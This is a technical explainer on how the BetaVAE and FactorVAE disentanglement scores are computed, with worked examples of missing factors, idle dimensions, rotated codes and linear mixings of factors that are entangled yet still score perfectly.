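# Why BetaVAE and FactorVAE disentanglement scores can be perfect for an entangled representation

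## How the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are computed

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are two measures of disentanglement in representations learned by neural networks. A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input such as a picture. It is disentangled when each number stands for only one underlying feature of the input. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the BetaVAE score in 2017 and the FactorVAE score in 2018. *How Not to Measure Disentanglement* lists both among five conventional ways to rate methods that learn disentangled representations. Newer papers still report them, including *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024), which also uses two other measures.

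Each score shares its name with a neural network from the same paper, β-VAE or FactorVAE, but the score is a test that one can run on any procedure that turns a picture into numbers. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's measures, calls the scores Z-diff and Z-min Variance.

### Factors, codes and disentanglement

Suppose a program draws pictures of a heart that differ only in the heart's horizontal position, size and orientation. These variables, which generate the data, are called factors, and K is the number of factors, here 3. A network turns each picture into a list of D numbers, called the picture's code, and each place in the list is one dimension of the code. The code is disentangled if the first number changes only when the heart moves, the second only when it changes size and the third only when it turns. It is entangled if,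 for example, the first number rises both when the heart moves right and when it grows.

The network usually learns from the pictures alone, but computing either score requires the factor values and new pictures in which one chosen factor stays the same while the rest vary. In practice, this restricts the scores mostly to synthetic images.

The definition above follows *β-VAE* by Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), who took it from earlier work by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors. Other definitions are also in use. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) use much the same wording but call it simplistic because it does not allow for correlated or hierarchical factors.

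Giving each factor its own dimension could help a classifier generalise. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a picture of a small green apple. If shape, colour and size vary independently, there can also be small red apples and big green ones. A classifier that recognises apples from a shape dimension alone will work on all of them, including combinations absent from its training data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) lists other hoped-for benefits from the literature, such as letting users remove irrelevant factors or work out what a picture would look like if one factor were different. A person could also read such a code one number at a time, which is the sense of "interpretable" that matters for these scores.

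The same study trained more than 12,000 models and could not confirm the hope that disentangled codes reduce the number of labelled examples a later task needs. Interpretability is therefore arguably a larger part of the case for disentanglement than it was at first.

"Disentangled" also covers several properties, and a representation can have one without the others. Carbonneau and colleagues separate three of them. Modularity means that each dimension carries at most one factor. Compactness means that each factor sits in as few dimensions as possible, ideally one. Explicitness means that one can recover the factor values from the whole code. Compactness is contested because two dimensions may well represent orientation better than one. An angle written as a single number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, whereas its sine and cosine change smoothly. In this report, "disentangled" means modular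 unless stated otherwise.

### The BetaVAE score

Higgins and colleagues held that, before 2017, the field had no general way to measure disentanglement. They rejected checking whether the dimensions of the code are statistically independent, because standard techniques such as principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) can produce independent dimensions from almost any data, and those dimensions need not correspond to position, size or anything else that a person would name.

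The BetaVAE score uses the known factors. If two pictures share an orientation and differ in everything else, a dimension that encodes only orientation will have the same value in both codes, while the other dimensions will generally differ. The score tests whether a simple classifier can identify the shared factor from the differences between such codes.

1. Choose one of the K factors at random, each with equal probability. Call it factor k.
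2. Draw a pair of pictures with the same value of factor k. Draw every other factor at random, separately for each picture.
3. Compute the codes of both pictures and take the absolute difference in each dimension.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for L pairs and average the results. This gives the difference vector, a list of D numbers.
5. Store the difference vector together with its label, k.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times, and train a linear classifier to predict k from the difference vector.
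7. Produce new difference vectors in the same way. The BetaVAE score is the proportion for which the classifier predicts the right factor.

In symbols, with $c_j(x)$ for dimension $j$ of the code of picture $x$, and $x_l, x'_l$ for the two pictures in pair $l$, the entries of the difference vector are

$$d_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left| c_j(x_l) - c_j(x'_l) \right|.$$

The shared value can change from pair to pair. One pair might show two upright hearts, and the next might show two hearts lying on their side. Both pairs count as "orientation fixed".

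For each factor, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the $d_j$ and adds a constant, then it picks the factor with the largest total. Higgins and colleagues chose such a weak classifier because a more powerful one might do the disentangling itself, and a high score would then be weak evidence that the code is disentangled. They used differences between codes, instead of the codes themselves, to make the classifier's inputs less noisy and less dependent on the particular pictures in the batch.

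### The FactorVAE score

One fault Kim and Mnih found in the BetaVAE score was that a trained model could get 100% while leaving out a factor altogether. Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, still fixes one factor but uses no pairs and has no weights to train. It finds the dimension that varies least while a factor is fixed, and counts how often each dimension varies least for each factor.

1. Compute the codes of a large random sample of pictures and note the standard deviation of each dimension. Discard dimensions that hardly vary at all.
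2. Choose a factor k at random and a random value for it. Draw L pictures that all have this value, with the other factors varying freely.
3. Compute their codes and divide each dimension by its standard deviation from step 1.
4. Compute the variance of each dimension within this batch, and note which dimension has the smallest. Call it j.
5. Record one vote: dimension j, factor k.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. Assign to each dimension the factor for which it received the most votes.
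7. Produce new batches in the same way. The FactorVAE score is the proportion in which the dimension of smallest variance has the right factor assigned to it.

The rule in step 6 is $C(j) = \arg\max_k V_{jk}$, where $V_{jk}$ is the number of votes that pair dimension $j$ with factor $k$. The rule can assign several dimensions to the same factor.

Step 4 records only the index of the dimension with the lowest variance and discards the variances themselves. A batch in which one dimension has variance 0 and the rest have variance 1 therefore produces the same vote as a batch in which that dimension has variance 0.90 and the next lowest has 0.91.

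The division in step 3 prevents a dimension from being chosen just because its values are small. Networks often leave some dimensions unused, and step 1 discards these near-constant dimensions because dividing by a standard deviation close to zero would amplify any noise left in them.

### Standard settings and the chance level

The original papers used different batch sizes and training procedures. Kim and Mnih averaged over 200 pairs to compute the BetaVAE score and used batches of 100 pictures for the FactorVAE score. They found that the BetaVAE score kept rising as they trained its classifier for longer, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same model.

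The settings that became standard come from the 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues, who wrote both scores from scratch and released them in a software library, disentanglement_lib. Google AI's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) announced the library together with more than 10,000 trained models, since repeating the whole study would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor. A larger follow-up, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describes the same settings:

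| Setting | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one batch | 64 pairs of pictures | 64 pictures |
| Batches for training | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Batches for testing | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Classifier | Logistic regression with default options | Majority vote |
| Dimensions removed | None | Those with variance below 0.05, estimated on 10,000 random pictures |

This implementation of the FactorVAE score divides each batch variance by the dimension's overall variance, whereas Kim and Mnih first divide the codes by the standard deviation. The two are equivalent because dividing a quantity by $s$ divides its variance by $s^2$. When the network outputs a probability distribution for each picture instead of a single list of numbers, as the VAE models described below do, both scores use the distribution's mean as the code.

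Both scores have a chance level of 1/K, the accuracy of a classifier that picks among the K factors at random. This is 33% for the three factors of the heart pictures, 25% for four factors and 10% for ten. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that one can use the chance level to rescale the scores towards a range from 0 to 1. The natural formula is $(s - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, which turns a raw score of 60% with four factors into about 47%.

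### A code that copies the factors

At a minimum, both scores should be perfect when the code consists of the true factors themselves. Changing the factors' order or units should not affect either score, since neither change makes the code harder to interpret.

Write x for position, s for size and r for orientation, and let each vary uniformly between 0 and 1. Take the code

$$c = (10r,\; -2x,\; 3s).$$

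It copies the factors, shuffles them, and multiplies each by a different number. Two independent draws from the range 0 to 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so a factor that varies freely contributes 1/3 times the size of its multiplier to the difference vector, and a fixed factor contributes nothing. With large batches the two algorithms then work with these numbers:

| Fixed factor | Difference vector (BetaVAE) | Variances after division (FactorVAE) |
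|---|---|---|
| Position x | 3.33, 0, 1.00 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Size s | 3.33, 0.67, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Orientation r | 0, 0.67, 1.00 | 0, 1, 1 |

In every row, the zero identifies the fixed factor. For the BetaVAE score, a linear classifier can give each factor a total equal to minus the entry of the dimension that carries it. The fixed factor's total is then 0 and all the others are negative, so choosing the largest total always identifies the fixed factor. For the FactorVAE score, dimension 2 is selected whenever position is fixed and at no other time, so all its votes go to position. The same is true of the other two dimensions and their factors. Both scores are therefore 1.

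Nothing in this argument depends on the multipliers 10, −2 and 3, or on there being three factors. Any code that copies, reorders and rescales its factors has exactly one zero per batch, and in a different place for each factor. (With batches of 64 there is a tiny chance that a free factor happens to take the same value throughout, which one can ignore.)

A perfect code does not need the division by the standard deviation, because a variance of zero stays zero at any scale. The division matters when the code is slightly off. Suppose dimension 1 still has a variance of 0.5 when orientation is fixed. Dimension 2 has a variance of only 0.33 even when position varies freely, because its multiplier is small, so without the division it would wrongly get the vote. After the division, the variance is about 0.06 for dimension 1 and 1 for dimension 2, so dimension 1 correctly gets the vote.

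The 0.05 cut-off makes the FactorVAE score depend on scale in one respect. If the multiplier for position were −0.5 instead of −2, the overall variance of that dimension would be about 0.02, and the standard implementation would discard it as unused. Batches with position fixed would then produce votes split evenly between the two remaining dimensions, the majority vote would never predict position, and the score would drop to about 2/3, even though the code would contain exactly the same information. This probably matters little for the models people usually test, because their training pulls the dimensions they use towards a variance of about 1, but it is worth checking for in codes from other sources.

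The same reasoning shows that, of the three properties, compactness does not affect the scores and explicitness hardly does. Representing orientation by two dimensions, its sine and its cosine, makes the code less compact. But both dimensions are constant when orientation is fixed, so whichever one is selected for the vote indicates orientation, and both scores stay at 1. Replacing each factor by a single bit that records whether it is above or below one half loses nearly everything about the exact position, size and orientation. Both scores are still 1, because the bit for the fixed factor is constant and the others vary.

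This fits how the literature classifies the two scores. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) describes them as focused primarily on modularity. The 2020 study by Locatello and colleagues describes them more narrowly as using a property called consistency, which means that when a factor stays fixed, some subset of the dimensions stays fixed too.

### The scores in the original β-VAE paper

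Higgins and colleagues also checked their score on the true factors and on a range of learned codes. They built a dataset of 737,280 pictures, each 64 by 64 pixels, showing a heart, an oval or a square at various horizontal and vertical positions, sizes and rotations. The classifier had to tell apart four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation), so chance accuracy was 25%. Higgins and colleagues presumably left out shape because β-VAE has trouble with it, as *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) suggests.

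Most of the models compared are variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which uses one network to compress a picture into a short code and another to rebuild the picture from that code. During training, a penalty pulls the codes towards a standard bell curve with independent dimensions. β-VAE is the same model with this penalty multiplied by β, here 4.

| Code | BetaVAE score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
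| DC-IGN, a model trained with partial labels | 99.3 ± 0.1% |
| β-VAE | 99.23 ± 0.1% |
| PCA, first ten components | 84.9 ± 0.4% |
| InfoGAN, a model trained without labels | 73.5 ± 0.9% |
| VAE | 61.58 ± 0.5% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 ± 0.8% |
| VAE before any training | 44.14 ± 2.5% |
| ICA, ten components | 42.03 ± 10.6% |

These figures somewhat overstate the trained models' performance. They come from training ten copies of each model, scoring every copy three times and discarding the lower half of the thirty results to exclude runs in which training had failed. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* later found β-VAE ahead of the plain VAE, but by less than in the original. Its scores for ICA lie between about 69% and 84%, far above the original 42%, mostly because ICA was carefully tuned.

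PCA scores 85% in the table, well ahead of both InfoGAN and the VAE. This is odd because Higgins and colleagues name PCA as a method whose dimensions do not in general align with the factors, which is why they wanted a new measure. Perhaps its components align with position better than expected on such simple pictures, or perhaps a code can score well without aligning with the factors. We can't tell which from the table alone.

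A second experiment in the paper tested how well a linear classifier could read the actual value of each factor from the code, for all five factors including shape. The classifier was right 43% of the time on average with the β-VAE code and 41% with the PCA code. For position, PCA was clearly better, at about 60% against roughly 50%. The classifier therefore did almost equally well on average with two codes whose BetaVAE scores are 14 points apart, as one would expect if the score has little to do with explicitness.

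Higgins and colleagues concluded that β-VAE had learned a very good disentangled representation because its score of 99.23% was close to the 100% for the true factors. They also plotted how each dimension responded to each factor and found a good, though not perfect, match. But the score alone doesn't establish their conclusion. The worked example proves that a code scores 1 if it copies every factor into its own dimension, but not that every code scoring 1 does this.

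A disentangled code is guaranteed a perfect score only if it encodes every factor. A code that copies only three of ten factors is perfectly modular, but its FactorVAE score is about 3/10 because the majority vote never predicts a missing factor. A perfect score would guarantee a disentangled code only if each algorithm gave less than a perfect score to every code whose dimensions mix factors. Neither algorithm checks whether a dimension that changes with one factor also changes with another.

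## A trained model that ignores one factor and still scores 100%

Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE on the original paper's pictures of hearts, ovals and squares, a dataset known as 2D Shapes or dSprites. They then varied one dimension of the code at a time and watched how the model's output picture changed. The model used only three dimensions, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation. Its BetaVAE score was still 100% on four factors, including orientation.

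Shape did not count towards this score. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Kim and Mnih explain that neither β-VAE nor their own model can represent shape properly, because shape has three discrete values while the code's dimensions are continuous. So the model's code had dimensions for only three of the dataset's five factors.

### How a linear classifier names the missing factor

For simplicity, we assume that the code is exactly (x, y, s), where x and y are the two positions and s is size, and that each factor, including orientation r, is uniform between 0 and 1. As before, a factor that varies freely contributes 1/3 to the difference vector and a fixed factor contributes 0. The classifier can use minus the first, second and third entries as its totals for x, y and s, and the constant −1/6 as its total for r.

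| Fixed factor | Difference vector | Total for x | Total for y | Total for s | Total for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 0.33, 0.33 | **0** | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| y | 0.33, 0, 0.33 | −0.33 | **0** | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| s | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | **0** | −0.17 |
| r | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | **−0.17** |

The largest total, in bold, is the right one in every row. The classifier identifies orientation by elimination. If none of the three entries is zero, the fixed factor must be orientation, the only factor that no dimension encodes.

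Random variation between batches rarely causes errors. With 64 pairs per batch, an entry that should be 0.33 is typically off by about 0.03, and the classifier errs only if the entry is off by at least 0.17. The measured score is therefore 100% for practical purposes.

Elimination works for one missing factor only. If the code also left out size, batches with size fixed and batches with orientation fixed would produce the same kind of difference vector, and the classifier would have to guess between them. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, make this point about both scores: neither can tell several missing factors apart. For a code that copies K − m factors and omits m of them, with m at least 1, the BetaVAE score comes to

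$$\frac{K-m}{K} + \frac{m}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{K-m+1}{K}.$$

A model can ignore one factor without lowering its score, but each further factor it ignores lowers the score by 1/K. By this formula, the model would have scored about 80% if shape had been counted as a fifth factor.

### Why trained models lose factors

In β-VAE's training, using a dimension lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstructed pictures by more than it adds to the penalty. Rotating an oval or a square in place changes few pixels compared with moving it across the picture. Higgins and colleagues already warned that raising β can make the model lose factors that change the pixels only slightly.

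Later work describes the same pressure. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) reports that VAE training often switches off many of the dimensions. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) analysed a simplified β-VAE with linear networks and Gaussian noise, and proved that any β above 1 drives the information about the factors to zero. Real networks are evidently less extreme, since Kim and Mnih's model kept three factors. Researchers are still working on the trade-off. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) starts from the observation that a stronger penalty improves disentanglement but leaves dimensions unused. FactorVAE can also lose factors. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with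 Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) reports that the FactorVAE model found too few factors half the time in tests on tabular data with known factors.

How much this matters for the BetaVAE score depends on how often a model loses exactly one of the factors being scored. Locatello and colleagues call this a corner case, whereas Duan and colleagues write that the score often overestimates disentanglement for this reason. On 2D Shapes, Duan and colleagues seem closer to the truth. Kim and Mnih report that β-VAE and FactorVAE both find position and size but struggle with orientation and shape, β-VAE especially. If shape is left out of the score, orientation is the one factor likely to be missing. In the workshop version, Kim and Mnih also found that β-VAE got higher BetaVAE scores than FactorVAE scores, and after looking at the pictures they attributed the difference to missing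 factors. Their own model, FactorVAE, reliably separated all four factors, and its two scores were similar.

The 99.23% that Higgins and colleagues reported in the original β-VAE paper is not necessarily an artefact, because two dimensions follow rotation in their response plots. But the plots cover only one model, and we can't tell from the average score whether the other runs also encoded rotation.

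Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β by comparing BetaVAE scores when a dataset has some labels. If a higher β loses one factor but separates the others more cleanly, the score reflects only the improvement. Someone who tunes β this way may therefore choose the model that is missing a factor.

### The other two objections, and the replacement

Kim and Mnih considered the missing factor the most important fault, but they had two more complaints about the linear classifier.

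One problem is that the score rises with the classifier's training time. Each evaluation took about half an hour on a GPU, so training until the score stopped rising was impractical. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* reports that the score also depends on the choice of classifier and, above all, on the number of pairs per batch. The settings that are now standard remove much of this sensitivity, and they use roughly the logistic regression solver that Kim and Mnih recommended.

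They also objected that a linear classifier can combine dimensions, so it could still identify a factor that corresponds to a weighted sum of several dimensions instead of to one. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) goes further, arguing that a high score does not guarantee an interpretable code because the classifier can do some unmixing of its own. This unmixing is limited, since the classifier receives only average absolute differences, from which it cannot reconstruct the factors. But it only has to tell K kinds of difference vector apart, which is much easier, as shown by the model that scores 100% while ignoring orientation.

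The FactorVAE score was meant to fix all three faults. Its majority-vote classifier has no weights to train, so the same votes always give the same result, and computing it takes a few seconds. Each vote uses the index of a single dimension, so the classifier cannot combine several. The classifier can predict a factor only if some dimension tends to vary least when that factor is fixed, which should prevent it from identifying a factor by elimination.

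### What the FactorVAE score gives the same code

With the code (x, y, s), the dimension that copies a fixed factor has variance 0 and is selected, as it was when the code copied every factor. But when orientation is fixed, all three variances differ from 1 only by random variation, typically about 0.11 in batches of 64, so the selection is random. One batch might give 0.94, 1.08 and 1.01, which selects x, and the next 1.12, 0.97 and 0.91, which selects s.

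With 10,000 training batches, each factor is fixed about 2,500 times. Dimension 1 therefore receives about 2,500 votes for x and about 833 for orientation, a third of the orientation batches, so the majority rule assigns it to x. The rule likewise assigns dimension 2 to y and dimension 3 to s, leaving none for orientation. The classifier therefore gets every test batch with orientation fixed wrong and every other batch right, for a score of 0.75.

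In general, a code that copies K − m factors and omits the other m gets a FactorVAE score of (K − m)/K. Each missing factor, including the first, now lowers the score by 1/K, so the repair works as intended for this type of code.

The change also affected how models ranked. Across Kim and Mnih's models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Locatello and colleagues later found that the two scores were among the pairs of measures that agreed most closely in their comparison, so how much the scores disagree depends on the models.

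### Why unused dimensions have to go

The calculation above assumed a code with three dimensions. Kim and Mnih's networks for 2D Shapes have ten, so a model that uses three leaves seven unused. If those seven are included when computing the FactorVAE score, the model can still get credit for the factor it ignores.

Dividing an idle dimension by its own standard deviation scales its remaining variation up to a variance of 1. Suppose this variation is noise unrelated to any factor. When x, y or s is fixed, the dimension that copies it still has variance 0 and is selected. When orientation is fixed, all ten dimensions have variances near 1, and an idle one is selected about seven times in ten.

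| Dimension selected | Votes for x | Votes for y | Votes for s | Votes for orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies x) | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| 2 (copies y) | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 250 |
| 3 (copies s) | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 4 to 10 (idle), together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 |

The idle dimensions receive votes for orientation and for nothing else, so the majority rule assigns all seven to orientation. The score rises to

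$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{7}{10} = 0.925,$$

although the code contains no information about orientation. This figure assumes that the noise is spread evenly, like the factors. If it follows a bell curve, its variance fluctuates more from batch to batch, the idle dimensions win about 85% of the orientation batches, and the score is about 0.96. More idle dimensions would push it closer still to 1. Kim and Mnih remark that the number of dimensions does not affect their score, since random guessing is right 1/K of the time whatever the number. That holds for the chance level, but not for a code with idle dimensions left in.

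They discard any dimension whose output distribution is, for every picture, the standard bell curve that the training penalty favours. Duan and colleagues instead use the standard implementation's variance cut-off of 0.05. For the model that ignores orientation, either rule should leave three dimensions and a score of 0.75.

Some descriptions of the score omit the step that removes idle dimensions. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) lists nine steps, and none of them removes a dimension. The definition in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) goes straight from dividing by the standard deviation to picking the smallest variance. Their scores may not be inflated, because the software may remove idle dimensions even if the papers omit this detail, or there may have been none to remove. But a reader who implements the score from such a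 description could give a model credit for a factor it has lost.

### Varying least is not the same as staying constant

Even without the idle dimensions, the vote goes to the dimension that varies least, even if it still varies a lot. The code (x, y, s) loses accuracy on orientation only because its three dimensions tie when orientation is fixed, which spreads the votes among them. Anything that breaks the tie consistently will restore the lost accuracy.

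If the same code gains a fourth dimension equal to x + y + s + r, orientation accounts for only a quarter of that dimension's variance, and anyone who read it as orientation would mostly be reading position and size. Fixing orientation lowers its variance from 1 to 0.75, while the other three dimensions stay at 1. With large batches, the fourth dimension therefore gets every orientation vote. It gets no other votes, because whenever x, y or s is fixed, the dimension that copies that factor has variance 0, so the FactorVAE score is 1. With batches of 64, random variation sometimes gives another dimension the lowest variance when orientation is fixed, and the score is about 0.97.

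## Two factors rotated by an angle

In the code (x, y, s, x + y + s + r), the first three dimensions each encode a single factor, and only the fourth mixes several. A rotation leaves every dimension mixed, and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores can still both be 1.

Suppose the hearts differ only in horizontal position and size. Let $z_1$ be position and $z_2$ size, each shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two vary independently. The code is

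$$c_1 = \cos\theta\, z_1 + \sin\theta\, z_2, \qquad c_2 = -\sin\theta\, z_1 + \cos\theta\, z_2.$$

If one plots every heart on a sheet of paper with position along one axis and size along the other, this code gives the heart's coordinates after someone has turned the axes by the angle θ. At 0 degrees it copies the factors. At 40 degrees it is

$$c_1 = 0.77\,z_1 + 0.64\,z_2, \qquad c_2 = -0.64\,z_1 + 0.77\,z_2.$$

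A heart of average size that sits one standard deviation to the right has $c_1 = 0.77$, and so does a centred heart that is 1.2 standard deviations larger than average. $c_1$ alone therefore doesn't determine position or size. The code as a whole still loses no information. For example, $0.77\,c_1 - 0.64\,c_2$ gives the position exactly.

Rotations are also a plausible way for training to go wrong. A VAE's training penalty pulls the codes towards a Gaussian that looks the same from every angle. If the factors also follow this Gaussian, rotating the code doesn't change its distribution, so matching the target distribution doesn't favor either version. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, which introduced the SlowVAE model, breaks this symmetry by training on pairs of pictures and assuming that most factors barely change from one picture to the next.

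### The scores at each angle

Each dimension has an overall variance of $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, so the division step of the FactorVAE score changes nothing. When position is fixed, only size varies, and it enters $c_1$ with weight $\sin\theta$ and $c_2$ with weight $\cos\theta$. The variance is therefore $\sin^2\theta$ in $c_1$ and $\cos^2\theta$ in $c_2$. When size is fixed, the two values swap.

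| Angle | Variances of c₁, c₂ with position fixed | Variances of c₁, c₂ with size fixed | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 40° | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.59, 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At 40 degrees, $c_1$ gets the vote whenever position is fixed and $c_2$ whenever size is fixed. These are the same votes as at 0 degrees, so the FactorVAE score is the same.

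For the BetaVAE score, let $m$ be the average absolute difference in the free factor over the pairs of a batch. The difference vector is $(m\sin\theta,\; m\cos\theta)$ when position is fixed and $(m\cos\theta,\; m\sin\theta)$ when size is fixed. Below 45 degrees the sine is smaller than the cosine, so the smaller entry shows which factor is fixed. The classifier can use minus the first entry as its total for position and minus the second as its total for size, as it would for a clean code.

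At 45 degrees the two entries are equal whichever factor is fixed, and both scores fall to the chance level of 50%. Past 45 degrees both scores return to 1, because $c_1$ now contains more size than position and the two dimensions have swapped roles. At 90 degrees the code is $(z_2, -z_1)$, which is disentangled again. As the angle increases from 0 towards 45 degrees, the code becomes more mixed, but both scores stay at 1.

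When position is fixed, $c_1$ has the lower variance in every batch, even a batch of two pictures, and even at 40 degrees, where 0.41 and 0.59 are not far apart. Random variation between batches does not change this, because both dimensions vary only through size, which keeps the ratio of their variances at $\tan^2\theta$. If size has a variance of 1.2 in one batch, the two dimensions have variances of 0.50 and 0.70. If it has a variance of 0.8 in the next, they have variances of 0.33 and 0.47. The entries of the difference vector grow and shrink together for the same reason.

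The standard implementation of the FactorVAE score does go wrong very close to 45 degrees, because of sampling error. It estimates each dimension's overall variance from 10,000 random pictures, and near this angle the two estimates typically differ by about 2%. At 44 degrees, the two dimensions' variances within a batch differ by 7%, which is enough to outweigh that error. At 44.9 degrees they differ by less than 1%, so the dimension with the larger overall estimate usually gets every vote, whichever factor is fixed, and the score drops to 50%.

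This is consistent with what Higgins and colleagues wrote about their score. They expected only that the dimension encoding the fixed factor would differ less, on average, than the others. The 40-degree code meets this condition. For Gaussian factors, the average difference is 0.73 in that dimension and 0.86 in the other. Their choice of a weak classifier does not prevent a rotated code from scoring perfectly either, because it only rules out nonlinear disentangling, and a rotation mixes the factors linearly.

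The result counts more against the FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih proposed as a replacement for the BetaVAE score. They were worried about codes in which each factor is a weighted sum of dimensions. The 40-degree code is one of these, and it also gets a perfect FactorVAE score.

### Which linear mixings get a perfect FactorVAE score

The calculation extends to any number of factors and dimensions. Write $c = Az$, where $a_{ik}$ is the weight of factor $k$ in dimension $i$, and let the factors be independent with variance 1. The overall variance of dimension $i$ is the sum of its squared weights. Fixing factor $k$ removes $a_{ik}^2$ from this sum. After the division, the variance in a large batch is therefore

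$$\frac{\sum_{j \neq k} a_{ij}^2}{\sum_{j} a_{ij}^2} = 1 - w_{ik}, \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{a_{ik}^2}{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}.$$

The weight share $w_{ik}$ is the fraction of dimension $i$'s variance that comes from factor $k$. The vote for factor $k$ goes to the dimension where this share is largest. Without ties, the score is the number of dimensions that receive a vote divided by $K$, so it is 1 exactly when each factor has its largest share in a different dimension. If several dimensions tie for a factor, the score is 1 only if none of them also has the largest share of another factor.

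This condition only compares a factor's shares across dimensions. It sets no minimum for the largest share and does not compare different factors' shares within one dimension, which someone interpreting that dimension would want to know.

With two factors and two dimensions, the condition is almost empty. If position has share $p_1$ in the first dimension and $p_2$ in the second, size has shares $1 - p_1$ and $1 - p_2$. Whichever dimension has more of position must have less of size. The two factors therefore always win in different dimensions, and the FactorVAE score is 1 for every mixing except a tie, $p_1 = p_2$. Here is a code in which size dominates both dimensions:

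| Dimension | Share of position | Share of size | Variance with position fixed | Variance with size fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.20 |
| $c_2 = z_1 + 3z_2$ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.10** |

The lower variance in each of the last two columns, shown in bold, determines the vote. The majority rule assigns $c_1$ to position, even though size accounts for four fifths of the variance of $c_1$. This assignment holds in every test batch.

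Others have noticed special cases. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed three weighted sums of Gaussian factors with a FactorVAE score of 1. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) attributes such cases to the score requiring, for each factor, only one dimension that responds little to the other factors. The table shows that the requirement is even weaker, since $c_1$ counts as the dimension for position although it responds more to size.

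### Which linear mixings get a perfect BetaVAE score

As the number of pairs per batch grows, the difference vector settles on its average, and this average depends only on which factor is fixed. The difference vectors therefore gather around K points, one for each factor. When the factors are Gaussian, the difference between two codes in dimension $i$ is also Gaussian, with twice the variance that remains after fixing factor $k$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the entries of point $k$ are

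$$\mu_{ki} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \sqrt{\sum_{j \neq k} a_{ij}^2}.$$

A natural way to guess the fixed factor is to choose the point nearest to the observed difference vector $d$. This looks like a nonlinear rule, because the squared distance is

$$\|d - \mu_k\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - 2\mu_k \cdot d + \|\mu_k\|^2.$$

The term $\|d\|^2$ is the same for every factor, so it doesn't affect which factor is chosen. The rule therefore picks the factor with the largest $\mu_k \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2$, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $d$ plus a constant. A linear classifier that computes one such sum per factor, like the one Higgins and colleagues used, can represent this rule. So if the K points are all different, the BetaVAE score is 1 once the batches are large enough.

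For Gaussian factors, two of the points coincide only if the two factors have the same weights, up to sign, in every dimension. Hardly any matrix has this property, so if one draws the weights at random from a continuous distribution, the BetaVAE score is 1 with probability 1, given large enough batches. The same rule applies to the model that did not encode orientation. One missing factor still has its own point, but two missing factors would share a point.

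The rule does not even require that the factors be recoverable from the code. If $z_3$ is orientation, the two-dimensional code $(2z_1 + z_2,\; z_3)$ merges position and size into one number, and no calculation can separate them again.

| Fixed factor | Average difference vector (BetaVAE) | Variances after division (FactorVAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.13, 1.13 | 0.2, 1 |
| Size | 2.26, 1.13 | 0.8, 1 |
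| Orientation | 2.52, 0 | 1, 0 |

The three points in the middle column are far enough apart that 64 pairs per batch give a BetaVAE score of practically 1. The FactorVAE score is 2/3, because the first dimension is selected for both position and size, and the majority rule can assign it to only one of them.

A single dimension can be enough for the BetaVAE score. If position, size and orientation have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a code that consists of one number, the average differences are 0.71, 0.94 and 1.07. With 64 pairs per batch these overlap somewhat and the classifier is right about 78% of the time. With 1,000 pairs it is right more than 99% of the time. The FactorVAE score for the same code is 33%, the chance level, since every vote goes to the only dimension there is. (This example does need a classifier that trains the three totals together. Separate yes-or-no tests for each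 factor would struggle with size, whose point lies between the other two.)

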